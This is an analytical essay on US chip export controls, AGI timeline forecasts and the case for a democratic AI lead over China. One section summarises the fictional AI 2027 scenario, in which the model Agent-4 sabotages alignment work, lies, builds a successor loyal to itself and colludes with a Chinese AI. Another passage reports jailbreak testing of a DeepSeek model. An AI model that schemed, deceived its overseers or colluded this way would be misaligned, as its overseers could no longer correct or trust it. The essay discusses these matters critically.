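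The paper's authors included staff of OpenAI and several research centres concerned with AI risk, as well as Yoshua Bengio. It appeared sixteen months after the first major controls, so it can't have inspired them. Similar ideas were circulating earlier. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical essay from 2025, traces them to Bostrom's writing on openness and to a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, whose authors included Miles Brundage and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic.

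For a while the United States used compute for both purposes. In October 2023 President Biden ordered American companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts. This ended the reporting rule, but the main controls on China remained in place.

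### The route from safety funders to the White House

The clearest link between AI safety circles and the chip controls is funding. In January 2019 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on risks from advanced AI, recommended a $55 million grant to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. It added $8 million and $38.9 million in 2021. CSET calls the foundation its main funder. CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, had run a research agency for the US intelligence services and had studied existential risk at the Future of Humanity Institute, where Armstrong and his colleagues wrote the 2013 race model.

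Open Philanthropy's stated reasons were close to the early case against racing. In *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, it wrote that national security officials often focus too much on technological superiority, and warned that "single-minded pursuit" of it could make accidents and arms races much worse. It hoped that better-informed officials would take those risks seriously.

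Some CSET scholars went on to recommend policies to preserve American superiority. Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan co-wrote reports urging the United States and its allies to tighten control over chips and chip-making equipment going to China, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. The National Security Commission on AI, set up by Congress and chaired by Schmidt, also recommended export controls in 2021. Matheny was one of its commissioners, and Chris McGuire led its research. During 2021, Matheny, McGuire and the three CSET scholars were all working in the Biden administration. Gregory Allen, an export-control specialist at another think tank, told The Wire China that CSET and the commission were the two most influential outside institutions on export controls.

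In government, the technology staff of the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates security policy for the president, led the work. Chivvis (2026), in a history of Biden's China policy for the Carnegie Endowment, reports that they expected AI's capabilities to grow exponentially with computing power. They wanted to act quickly because a small early restriction would then have a large effect years later. Few people outside the leading AI companies expected such growth at the time. In the Council on Foreign Relations discussion *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, the writer Sebastian Mallaby credits the administration with foresight for acting a month before ChatGPT came out.

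Officials did not always lead with this reasoning in public. Chhabra, one of the main architects of the controls, now heads national security policy at Anthropic. In a September 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he said that language models had been a big focus in 2022, but that the use of chips to model nuclear weapons was the concern people most easily understood.

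The record therefore supports much of what critics say about this network. A funder worried about AI risk paid for the think tank, its scholars proposed controls, and several of them then helped write the controls. But there is little evidence that they acted out of fear of misalignment. Chivvis reports mostly military and economic motives: China's armed forces were catching up, and the first country to build AGI might gain lasting power.

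CSET's influence on the policy is also easy to exaggerate. The first Trump administration had already restricted sales to the Chinese company Huawei in 2019. In 2020 it extended American rules to foreign-made chips that relied on American technology. It also pressed the Netherlands to limit ASML's sales to China. McGuire told The Wire China that analysts had noticed a chokepoint in the supply chain and that the Trump administration had shown the legal tools existed.

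The Cairo Review essay makes the stronger claim that former CSET officials "heavily influenced" the thinking of Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser. They worked for Sullivan and he backed their plan, but he may have backed it because he already agreed with them. Their jobs alone don't show whether they changed his mind. Transformer, which discloses that Open Philanthropy is its main funder, gives a similar account. It adds that the foundation also funded the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. These grants gave people concerned about AI risk better access to government, but they don't show that the foundation chose the policies those people then supported.

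### The controls and their later changes

The NSC staff had a plan by late 2021, but the Treasury Department resisted. Its leaders expected China to catch up anyway, and thought America would have more leverage if Chinese AI ran on American technology. They also thought cutting China off would encourage it to build its own chip industry. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo leaned the same way. Biden sided with the NSC, and the argument over how far to go delayed the rules until 7 October 2022. China's military exercises around Taiwan that August, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited the island, also influenced the timing.

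Under the 2022 rules, sellers needed a licence to export the most powerful AI chips and some chip-making equipment to China, and the US government would normally refuse it. By the end of January 2023, Japan and the Netherlands had agreed to impose their own controls.

Three weeks before the rules came out, Sullivan announced that the United States would seek "as large of a lead as possible" over China in chips. It had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead. Chivvis explains that a fixed gap no longer seemed safe because China could connect many older chips to match the computing power of fewer new ones.

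This goal fits a contest for power better than it fits the 2013 race model. In that model, extending a lead does not improve safety further once the lead is as large as the rival's enmity.

The rules have since changed many times, sometimes becoming stricter and sometimes looser. This summary draws on The Wire China, the Cairo Review essay and two law firms' notes, Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

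| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | The ban extends to the weaker chips Nvidia had designed for China, and to Chinese companies' facilities abroad |
| December 2024 | New limits cover high-bandwidth memory and more chip-making equipment |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration bans sales to China of Nvidia's H20, another chip designed to comply with earlier limits |
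| May 2025 | It announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| August 2025 | It allows H20 sales in return for 15% of the revenue |
| January 2026 | It begins to consider sales of the stronger H200 case by case, instead of presuming refusal |
| November 2026 | It requires licences for chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies |

The November 2026 rule dealt with a gap in the earlier ones. A company in Beijing that couldn't buy an advanced chip could still rent time on thousands of them in a Malaysian data centre. Some companies may also have bought chips through foreign subsidiaries. Quartz (2026) reports that this loophole appeared after the administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, and that officials issued guidance in May 2026 insisting such sales had needed a licence since 2023. The House of Representatives voted 369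 to 22 for a bill to restrict chip rentals, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*.

The new rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world that provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. That is far fewer than a leading Chinese developer would want, because training an advanced model usually takes tens of thousands of chips. Data centres already over the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

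Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the administration sees a high risk that someone will pass them on to China. The rule exempts American companies that file monthly reports, as well as the recommendation systems of online shops and social media (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule but said that the NSC and the Treasury had written it (BIS, 2026). The Treasury had been the loudest opponent of strict controls in 2021.

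### Did the controls lengthen the lead?

The controls could slow Chinese AI for some years and still speed up the Chinese chip industry. Evidence for one effect therefore doesn't refute the other, though people on each side often argue as if it did.

Nvidia's sales show how incomplete the early controls were. Its revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, partly because it designed weaker chips that the rules allowed. But its sales elsewhere grew faster, so China's share of its revenue fell from 21% to 13%.

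Introl, which sells data-centre services, concludes that the controls have widened the American advantage in computing power. According to the Cairo Review essay, Anthropic's Jack Clark said that DeepSeek, whose models impressed many Americans in early 2025, might be a closer competitor if it had as much computing power as it wanted. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and campaigns for the controls, but Clark's claim is plausible, since more computing power has helped every other leading developer.

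The best sign of growing Chinese self-sufficiency is Huawei's revenue from AI chips, which the company expects to reach $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to The Dossier's *How The Biden Administration Built China's AI Industry* (2026). The newsletter treats this growth as proof that the controls created a Chinese industry. But the figures don't show how good the chips are, or how many Huawei would have sold without the controls.

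Chhabra argues that China would have built its own chips even without the controls. Beijing had already learned from the first Trump administration's actions against Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese company, that it couldn't rely on American suppliers. He says that in many industries China has bought foreign technology until it could make its own, then pushed the foreign company out. The 2017 plan partly supports him, since its drafters were already worried about high-end chips. But a Chinese company that can't buy Nvidia's best chips has more reason to order from Huawei, so the controls probably sped up a process that had already begun.

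Nobody can observe what China would have achieved with unlimited access to American chips. China's current supply is also uncertain, because sales figures leave out smuggled and rented chips. The 90-day deadline in the November 2026 rule suggests that officials thought some foreign data centres were already supplying Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power. If so, the controls had held China back less than the official restrictions implied. Raimondo, who spent years enforcing the controls, said in December 2024 that "trying to hold China back is a fool's errand".

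### Time for safety and the cost to cooperation

Supporters reply that the controls only have to work for a short time. Chhabra told ChinaTalk that hardware would be America's advantage for the next several years, and that AI could gain transformative capabilities within three years. If that is right, it matters little whether China can make excellent chips in ten years. But if transformative AI is twenty years away, the controls may have used up America's leverage too early.

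Chhabra's own reasons are about national security, including cyberattacks and the Chinese military's use of commercial AI. The safety argument also depends on how American companies would use a longer lead. If chip controls extended their lead over China from four months to ten, they could spend the extra six months on safety and still be four months ahead.

But the controls don't require companies to spend the time on safety, and a company that paused for six months might lose its place to an American rival long before a Chinese one caught up. That requirement would have to come from some other rule or agreement.

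Critics think the controls have damaged the best route to such an agreement. The Cairo Review essay argues that no global safety rules can work without China, and that American policy has blocked progress towards them. It also warns of war over Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips. Chinese leaders might act against Taiwan if they believed that American companies were close to AGI. The essay notes that Amodei, who now supports the controls, warned in 2017 that a race between the two countries could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen".

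Transformer gives an example of harm to cooperation. At a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, just after the Trump administration published an AI plan that opened by declaring a race for "global dominance", a Chinese participant said the declaration made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. The complaint was about the language of a race, not the chip controls, which may have done more or less harm.

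Relations between the governments were poor for many reasons besides chips. Chivvis describes Chinese officials who saw military talks as a reward for good American behaviour, and quarrels over Taiwan, the war in Ukraine and a Chinese balloon that drifted over the United States. AI safety came up only late in Biden's term. In November 2024, two years after the first controls, Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. So the controls did not prevent every agreement on AI, but this one did not require either country to slow its progress. A deal on the pace of AI development would be much harder to reach.

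The United States could also offer to relax the controls in exchange for Chinese commitments on safety. This would give up part of the US lead, but it might lower the danger from both countries' AI. So far the US government has used the controls mainly to bargain over trade. In August 2025, the Trump administration let Nvidia resume selling the H20 chip to China in exchange for a share of the company's revenue.

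## How shorter timelines changed the argument

Chip controls that work for only a few years are worth much more if powerful AI arrives within those years. When Armstrong and his co-authors modelled the race in 2013, most experts thought powerful AI was decades away. By 2026, some well-known forecasters expected AI to take over software engineering before the end of the decade. People who wanted to win the race and people who wanted to stop it both used such forecasts to argue for urgent action.

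### How the forecasts moved

In 2012 and 2013 the philosopher Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked AI experts when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023 about a harder test, which required unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

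Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, forecasts an earlier step, the "Automated Coder", because automating software work might speed up everything that comes after it. An AI company has reached this step when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo brought his median date for this step forward by more than a year.

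| Date of forecast | Forecasters | Event | Date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | AI experts | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| 2016 | AI researchers | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
| 2022 | AI researchers | Same as 2016 | About 2060 |
| 2023 | AI researchers | Same as 2016 | 2047 |
| April 2025 | Eli Lifland | Any coding task at an AI company, faster and more cheaply than its best engineer | 2030 |
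| Around the start of 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Late 2029 |
| Early 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |

Even the latest of the four surveys is three years old, so its estimate of 2047 is too old to cite as experts' current view. The table also doesn't show a single trend, because the surveys didn't all ask the same question, and a machine that can replace programmers may still be unable to do many other jobs. Only Grace's three surveys are directly comparable. Their estimate hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, then fell by about 13 years in one year. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys, which probably explains much of the drop.

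Forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023, Grace's team asked some respondents when machines would be able to take over every occupation, and their combined answer was 2116. That is 69 years later than the 2047 forecast for machines that can do every task better than people. Such machines could presumably do every occupation, so most of the difference must come from how people react to the wording.

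The newer forecasts have moved in both directions. A few months after publishing *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues revised their model, which moved its median date for a superhuman coder a year and a half later. They then shortened their timelines in early 2026, when Lifland's median for the Automated Coder moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). The group's timelines had shortened slightly more by the middle of the year, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). A policy that makes sense if AI arrives in 2028 but not if it arrives in 2030 therefore depends on a difference about as large as these revisions.

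Companies also set dates for themselves. OpenAI wrote that it was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028 (cited in Abu Baker, 2026, *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, LessWrong). OpenAI knows more about its own research than outsiders do, but it also benefits when investors think it is close to that goal.

### Two conclusions from the same premise

If superintelligence were thirty years away, a lead of a few months today would have little bearing on who builds it. In that time, China could develop its own chip industry, and its government could change. There would also be time for treaties, which can be slow. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after the United States used nuclear weapons.

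If powerful AI is two years away, China can't build a leading chip industry in time and will probably have the same government. Whoever has the most computing power and the best models today is likely to get there first. Aschenbrenner drew this conclusion in *Situational Awareness*, and Anthropic makes a similar argument in a paper on AI leadership in 2028. Anthropic writes that accelerating progress makes government action "more urgent". It thinks the United States and its allies may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they enforce chip controls and stop Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models.

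The argument that a country should stay ahead because advanced AI is coming soon also assumes that whoever builds it first will gain lasting power and will be able to control it. Shorter timelines make the second assumption less plausible, because they leave less time to learn how to prevent misalignment.

For example, suppose researchers need three more years to learn how to make superintelligence safe. If superintelligence is twenty years away, they will finish in time even if everyone races. If it is two years away, they will be a year short, and a leader who spends a six-month lead on safety will make up half of that. If they need seven years instead of three, they will be five years short, and the same lead will make up a tenth of that. As timelines shorten, a lead becomes more valuable but less likely to be enough.

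Kokotajlo's group also expects powerful AI soon, but it proposes a joint slowdown in *AI 2040*. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo wants companies to be open about everything except their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that outsiders can check what they are doing. Rodriguez and Cox write in a summary of the plan that the extra years would be used to solve alignment and keep the changes reversible.

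Short timelines also make this plan harder to carry out, because diplomats would have as little time as safety researchers. Someone who thinks AI is two years away and wants a treaty first has to believe either that governments can act far faster than they did on nuclear weapons, or that developers will slow down while governments negotiate.

A person's timelines are a poor guide to whether they favour racing. Their stance depends more on whether they see misalignment or a Chinese victory as the greater danger, and on whether they think China would keep an agreement.

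### *AI 2027* as a worked case

*AI 2027* is the best-known attempt to work through a race on short timelines. It centers on two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. In the scenario, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026, and other American companies are three to nine months behind. China has about 12% of the world's computing power for AI, much of it in older or smuggled chips.

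In the scenario *AI 2027*, the American company OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can do AI research. By January 2027 its model Agent-2 has tripled the speed at which the company improves its algorithms. Chinese spies steal the model's weights in February. By August OpenBrain's Chinese rival, DeepCent, is only two months behind, although it still progresses more slowly because it has fewer chips. The American lead shrinks mostly because of the theft. Competition alone might have lengthened it, since the company whose AI is best at research also improves fastest.

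In September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which does AI research better than any human. The safety team finds signs that it is working against them. For example, it gets better at some alignment tasks when they add random noise to its workings, as if it had been using some of its intelligence to sabotage them. The team wants to stop using it, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is close behind. After a whistleblower tells the press, a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story splits into two endings.

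In the race ending of AI 2027, the committee keeps using Agent-4, which designs a successor loyal to Agent-4 instead of to people. By November DeepCent is three months behind. Chinese researchers have convinced their country's leader that misalignment is a real danger, and he offers major concessions for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the American president, "Why stop when we are winning?" and the race continues. Later the American and Chinese AIs make a deal with each other, and in 2030 their joint successor kills nearly everyone.

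In the slowdown ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, researchers catch it lying, and OpenBrain shuts it down. The company goes back to weaker models and builds new ones whose reasoning people can read. To keep its lead meanwhile, it gets its American rivals' computing power, which raises its share of the world total from 20% to about 50%. Humans stay in control, but only a small group has much say. Kokotajlo and colleagues prefer slowing down at the branching point but don't recommend everything that happens in either ending.

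In the race ending, the Americans continue with a two-month lead because they think stopping is too risky, and still continue at three months, when China wants a deal, because they see no need to stop. This is a serious objection to the idea that a lead will provide time for safety, because someone still has to decide to use it that way.

The Americans may also have more time to pause than they think. DeepCent is where OpenBrain was two months ago, but catching up could take it longer than two months if OpenBrain stopped. In August, AI makes OpenBrain's research on algorithms 25 times faster than it would be without AI, while DeepCent's is only 10 times faster. If OpenBrain had worked at that speed for the whole two months, DeepCent would need about five months to do the same research. The real figure would be lower, because OpenBrain was slower at first and DeepCent would speed up. Still,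 OpenBrain could probably investigate Agent-4 for two months without losing its lead.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but they chose the scenario's events, so those events are not evidence about how real officials would behave. The scenario's assumption about the gap in mid-2026 is easier to check.

### How large the gap was in 2026

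The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It measures China's lag on a given day by finding the last day when the best American model scored no more than a point above the best Chinese model of the given day. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14 months. The scenario's guess of six months was close to that average.

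In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American leaders had taken comfort in estimates of a six- to twelve-month lead. The headline was an exaggeration, since Kimi K3 scored 157.3 on Epoch AI's scale, while the best American model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had scored 162.5 in June. Kimi K3's score fell between those of two OpenAI models from early February (156.2) and early March (158.6).

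But the gap did shrink suddenly when Kimi K3 came out. By Epoch's method, it was about seven months the day before and about four and a half months the day after. The gap usually grows by a day each day until a better Chinese model appears, and then it drops, so both supporters and opponents of a slowdown can quote a date that suits their argument.

They can also pick whichever Chinese company suits their argument. In spring 2026 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, estimated that DeepSeek's new model was about eight months behind the frontier and found that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasts this with figures from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which show a roughly constant gap. Four days before DeepSeek's release, Moonshot had released a better model, which was only five months behind by Epoch's method. NDTV reports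 that the UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months for several Chinese open-weight models, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

Companies' tests of their own models call for more caution. Moonshot published results for its Kimi K3 model on 35 benchmarks, and the model beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of them, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Moonshot chose which benchmarks to publish, so even these results may overstate the model's performance.

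In November, Abu Baker wrote on LessWrong that *AI 2027* had wrongly predicted a Chinese lag of only one to three months, and cited an analysis by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, as evidence that the real gap was larger. A commenter, StanislavKrym, pointed out that the scenario puts the lag at six months in mid-2026 and at two months only after the theft. He added that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October, scored 162 on Epoch's index, about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro from 23 April. Abu Baker accepted the correction.

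Epoch AI's data confirm that GPT-5.5 Pro came out on 23 April and scored 161.7, but they end in early August, so the Kimi score rests on StanislavKrym's reading of Epoch's chart. If he read it correctly, the two models came out exactly six months apart. Epoch's own method would start counting in August at the earliest, because no American model in its data scored more than a point above 162. That would make the gap less than three months.

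So the same two scores can give a lag of six months or less than three. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's 90% range for Kimi K3 is about five points wide, and the best models have been gaining about 14 points a year, so the range covers roughly four months of progress. A difference of a month or two is therefore too small to rely on. All these comparisons also leave out models that companies have built but not released, and the American lead may be larger or smaller with those included.

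### What a six-month gap allows

Abu Baker thinks the gap is large enough for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to slow down for about a month without an agreement with China. That seems right if all three take part. A one-month slowdown would leave most of a six-month lead intact, and would leave some lead even if the true gap were three months. The companies could use the time to run more safety tests or investigate a model that was behaving suspiciously.

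One company has much less room to stop on its own. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 topped its index for about a year after its release in March 2023, but that no model since has stayed on top for much more than three months. The American lead belongs to several companies that keep overtaking one another, so a company that stopped alone would soon fall behind.

Six months is also too short for the more ambitious safety plans. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and *AI 2040* allows a decade. Even the 24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for would cover only a fifth of that. People who think alignment needs this long have to get China to slow down too, or accept that China will overtake the United States.

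If American companies stopped improving their models entirely, China might catch up sooner than the length of the American lead suggests. Had they stopped when Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June, China would have drawn level by 23 October, four and a half months later, if the reported score for Kimi K3.1 Pro is right.

That calculation assumes Chinese developers would have progressed just as fast with nobody ahead of them, and they might not have. Anthropic blames their closeness partly on distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. *Why America Wins*, from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, argues that secrets about algorithms leak easily, so a big gap between the countries is hard to maintain. If Chinese companies rely heavily on copying, an American pause would slow them too, and the lead would last longer than the calculation implies. Better security would also help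 preserve the lead, since one theft like the one in *AI 2027* could wipe out most of a six-month lead in a day.

A lead of a few months would also matter more if AI began doing most AI research. At the pace of early 2026, six months was roughly the gap between GPT-5.2 Pro, released in December 2025, and Claude Fable 5. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 makes research on algorithms 50 times faster, so six months would bring 25 years of progress at the old rate. A country with that lead might be impossible to resist, so even a short lead worries people who fear a Chinese victory. But the leading country's researchers would also have only six months to understand systems that would once have taken 25 years to develop.

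## The argument for a democratic lead

If even a short lead in AI could bring lasting power, it matters a great deal who has it. The argument that democracies should have it rests on six premises:

1. Powerful AI is coming soon.
2. It will give great power to whoever has it.
3. Authoritarian control of it would be very bad and might last.
4. China will not stop developing it if others do.
5. A country that is ahead can spend its lead on safety.
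6. Democracies would use powerful AI acceptably.

The 2013 race model treats all leaders alike, so only the premises about authoritarian and democratic governments give a reason to want the United States to lead.

Aschenbrenner and Amodei are the argument's best-known advocates. Both used to work at OpenAI, Aschenbrenner on a team looking for ways to control AI much smarter than people. According to a reading guide from Aalborg University, OpenAI fired him in April 2024 after he raised security concerns, and he later founded an investment fund that manages over $1.5 billion. Lawfare reported that he was already raising money for a fund based on his thesis when *Situational Awareness* came out. Both men had a financial stake in fast AI progress, though both also warned that it could end in catastrophe.

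### How soon and how powerful

Aschenbrenner thought AGI could arrive as early as 2027. *Summary of Situational Awareness The Decade Ahead* explains that he expected vastly superhuman AI about a year later because AGI would speed up AI research. In January 2025, Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.

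His main evidence is the scaling laws, the finding that AI gets steadily better at a wide range of tasks as developers put more resources into training it. In his hypothetical example, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, one that costs $10 million might solve 40%, and one that costs $100 million might solve 60%. Developers also keep finding cheaper ways to reach a given level of performance, and they spend the savings on training better models.

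This trend is good evidence that AI will keep improving, but getting a date from it requires guessing how much improvement is enough. Later events have supported the early dates. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that by January 2026, AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products.

Amodei compares powerful AI to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in mid-2026, he imagined a government with 100 million of these geniuses putting 10 million to work on military strategy, 10 million on making drones, 10 million on new weapons, and so on. He thought a nation three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, his chapter on China, Aschenbrenner likewise expected superintelligence to give "a decisive economic and military advantage".

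Analogies like these illustrate the premise but don't support it. Anthropic's paper on competition with China, *2028* (2026), gives a more concrete example. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software flaws on its own. With its help, the makers of Firefox fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure. The example shows that a new model can bring a sudden advantage in one field. It is weaker evidence of a decisive overall advantage, since other developers can build similar models later.

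An advantage would last only if it reinforced itself. Amodei thinks this might happen, because AI systems can help build better ones. Anthropic expects computing power to produce better algorithms, and therefore a durable lead. But the company also objects to the word "race", because it wrongly suggests a finish line. Without a finish line, democracies have less reason to take risks to be first.

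### What an authoritarian government might do

Dictators need many people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei fears that AI would remove this limit on their power. Armed drones could follow every citizen, and AI could read all of a country's messages and list everyone who disagrees with the government. Citizens without comparable AI would find such a government very hard to overthrow, so he thinks it might last.

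Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies have used facial recognition, biometric data and communications monitoring on a scale that human officers could not have managed alone. This is strong evidence about how the Chinese government would use better tools. Any claim that the result would be permanent is a prediction that nobody can test in advance.

But a lead alone would not prevent this. If China developed powerful AI two years after the United States, its government could still use it against its own citizens. Americans might be safe from attack because their own AI would be stronger, but to protect people in China, the leading countries would have to use their advantage to pressure the Chinese government or offer it incentives. The argument therefore needs a plan for using a lead, and Amodei's entente strategy is the most detailed one.

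### Whether China would stop

Amodei wrote that if every company in the democratic world stopped or slowed down, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". His main reasons were that AI has enormous economic and military value and that nobody has a good way to enforce a promise to give it up. He told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that no law binds both the United States and China. He had also heard that Chinese officials showed little interest when an American delegation raised AI safety, though he had not been there.

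Aschenbrenner thought a safety treaty was fanciful. In his view, governments that understood AI well enough to fear it would also understand how much they could lose by falling a few months behind.

These are good reasons to doubt that China would stop just because America had, but weaker reasons to doubt that it would join an agreement binding both countries. Such an agreement would remove the danger of falling behind, as long as each side could check that the other was complying. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether such checks are possible, which is both a technical and a political question.

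Amodei accepted that truly convincing evidence of danger might change both governments' minds, and he told people who want a pause that their "number one task should be to develop that evidence". A commenter on *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a review of his January 2026 essay, asked how plausible it was that he did not already have evidence that would make China stop. The question is fair, because companies like Anthropic can study their most capable models before anyone else can, and so are better placed than advocates of a pause to do part of this work.

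### Whether democracies would behave

Aschenbrenner trusted America's checks and balances, which had survived earlier technological revolutions. Amodei was also hopeful in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), though he saw no strong reason to think that AI naturally favours democracy. He thought that if democracies controlled the most powerful systems, they could supply people everywhere with information that dictators could not block, which might gradually make the world more democratic.

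By 2026 Amodei was more worried than before about democracies themselves. He ranked them second among the actors most likely to seize power with AI, after the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of AI companies. A government that wants to turn an army against its own people needs soldiers who will obey, but a handful of officials might be able to run an army of drones. He argued that democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He regarded domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda as entirely illegitimate.

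In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he turned this into proposals for new laws. The United States would ban the use of fully autonomous weapons against Americans and stop agencies from buying personal data in bulk for surveillance. Anyone facing government action, such as a lawsuit, would have the right to AI advice at least as good as the government's. He proposed these laws because he thinks existing ones are not ready for powerful AI, so the premise that democracies would use it acceptably depends partly on the hope that they will update their laws first.

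For the argument to hold, democracies must be better than the alternative, but they can still be far from perfect. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* states a preference for an American AI dystopia over a Chinese one, but denies that these are the only choices. The standard also gets higher the longer the lead lasts. If the United States leads for only a few years, it matters how the present government and perhaps the next would behave, but if the lead might last for generations, every later American government would have to be trustworthy as well.

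### From careful developers to a democratic coalition

An earlier version of the argument distinguished AI developers by how careful they were, not by whether they were in democracies. In his December 2022 essay *Racing through a minefield*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, compared AI development to a race through a minefield in which any runner who steps on a mine could kill all the others. A careful developer that moves too fast might cause the disaster itself, but one that moves too slowly could let less careful developers get ahead. Karnofsky also recommended that careful developers try to avoid races.

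The case for a democratic lead also depends on developers in democracies being more careful. Anthropic offers some evidence that they are. As of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety test results. The US government's testing centre found that one of DeepSeek's models complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These differences are large, but they concern misuse, and a company whose models refuse to help criminals may still not know how to control a superintelligence.

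The later texts differ most in what they offer China and in how they treat misalignment:

| Author and date | Terms for China | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, December 2022 | None; the essay is about developers | The central danger |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | A share of the peaceful benefits, once America is clearly winning | Unsolved but solvable; failure could be catastrophic |
| Amodei, October 2024 | All the benefits, if it gives up competing | Outside the main subject, which is AI's benefits |
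| Amodei, January 2025 | No bargain, but everyone should benefit | Not discussed |
| Amodei, January 2026 | No general bargain; some hope of cooperation on biological weapons | A real risk, discussed at length |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Talks on safety, preferably from a large lead | Hardly mentioned; the safety examples are mostly about misuse |
| Amodei, mid-2026 | Membership of the coalition, if it meets the standards | A risk that developers should have to test for |

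Aschenbrenner called the control of AI much smarter than people "an unsolved technical problem" and thought things could easily go badly wrong if AI improved very fast, according to the chapter abstracts in BMann Consulting's *Article*. He wanted the government to take over the leading projects, and expected superintelligence to become America's most important national defence project. He thought the United States should offer China a deal only once it was sure to win. It would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits, in return for common safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence.

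Amodei's entente strategy follows a similar order. A coalition of democracies first secures its supply of chips, builds AI quickly and delays its adversaries by keeping chips and chip-making tools from them. It then uses AI to gain military superiority, which Amodei called the stick, and offers a share of AI's benefits to countries that support its effort to promote democracy, which he called the carrot. He compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. As more countries join, the remaining adversaries become isolated, until they would do better to stop competing and take the same deal. Amodei hoped the result might be an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union fell. He described the plan as his current guess.

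Some of this was already American policy. The new part, according to *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, was to use the benefits of AI to persuade autocracies to stop competing, and then use AI to defeat their censorship and help their societies become democratic. These two aims conflict, because a Chinese leader who expected the coalition to undermine his government after he took the deal would have little reason to take it.

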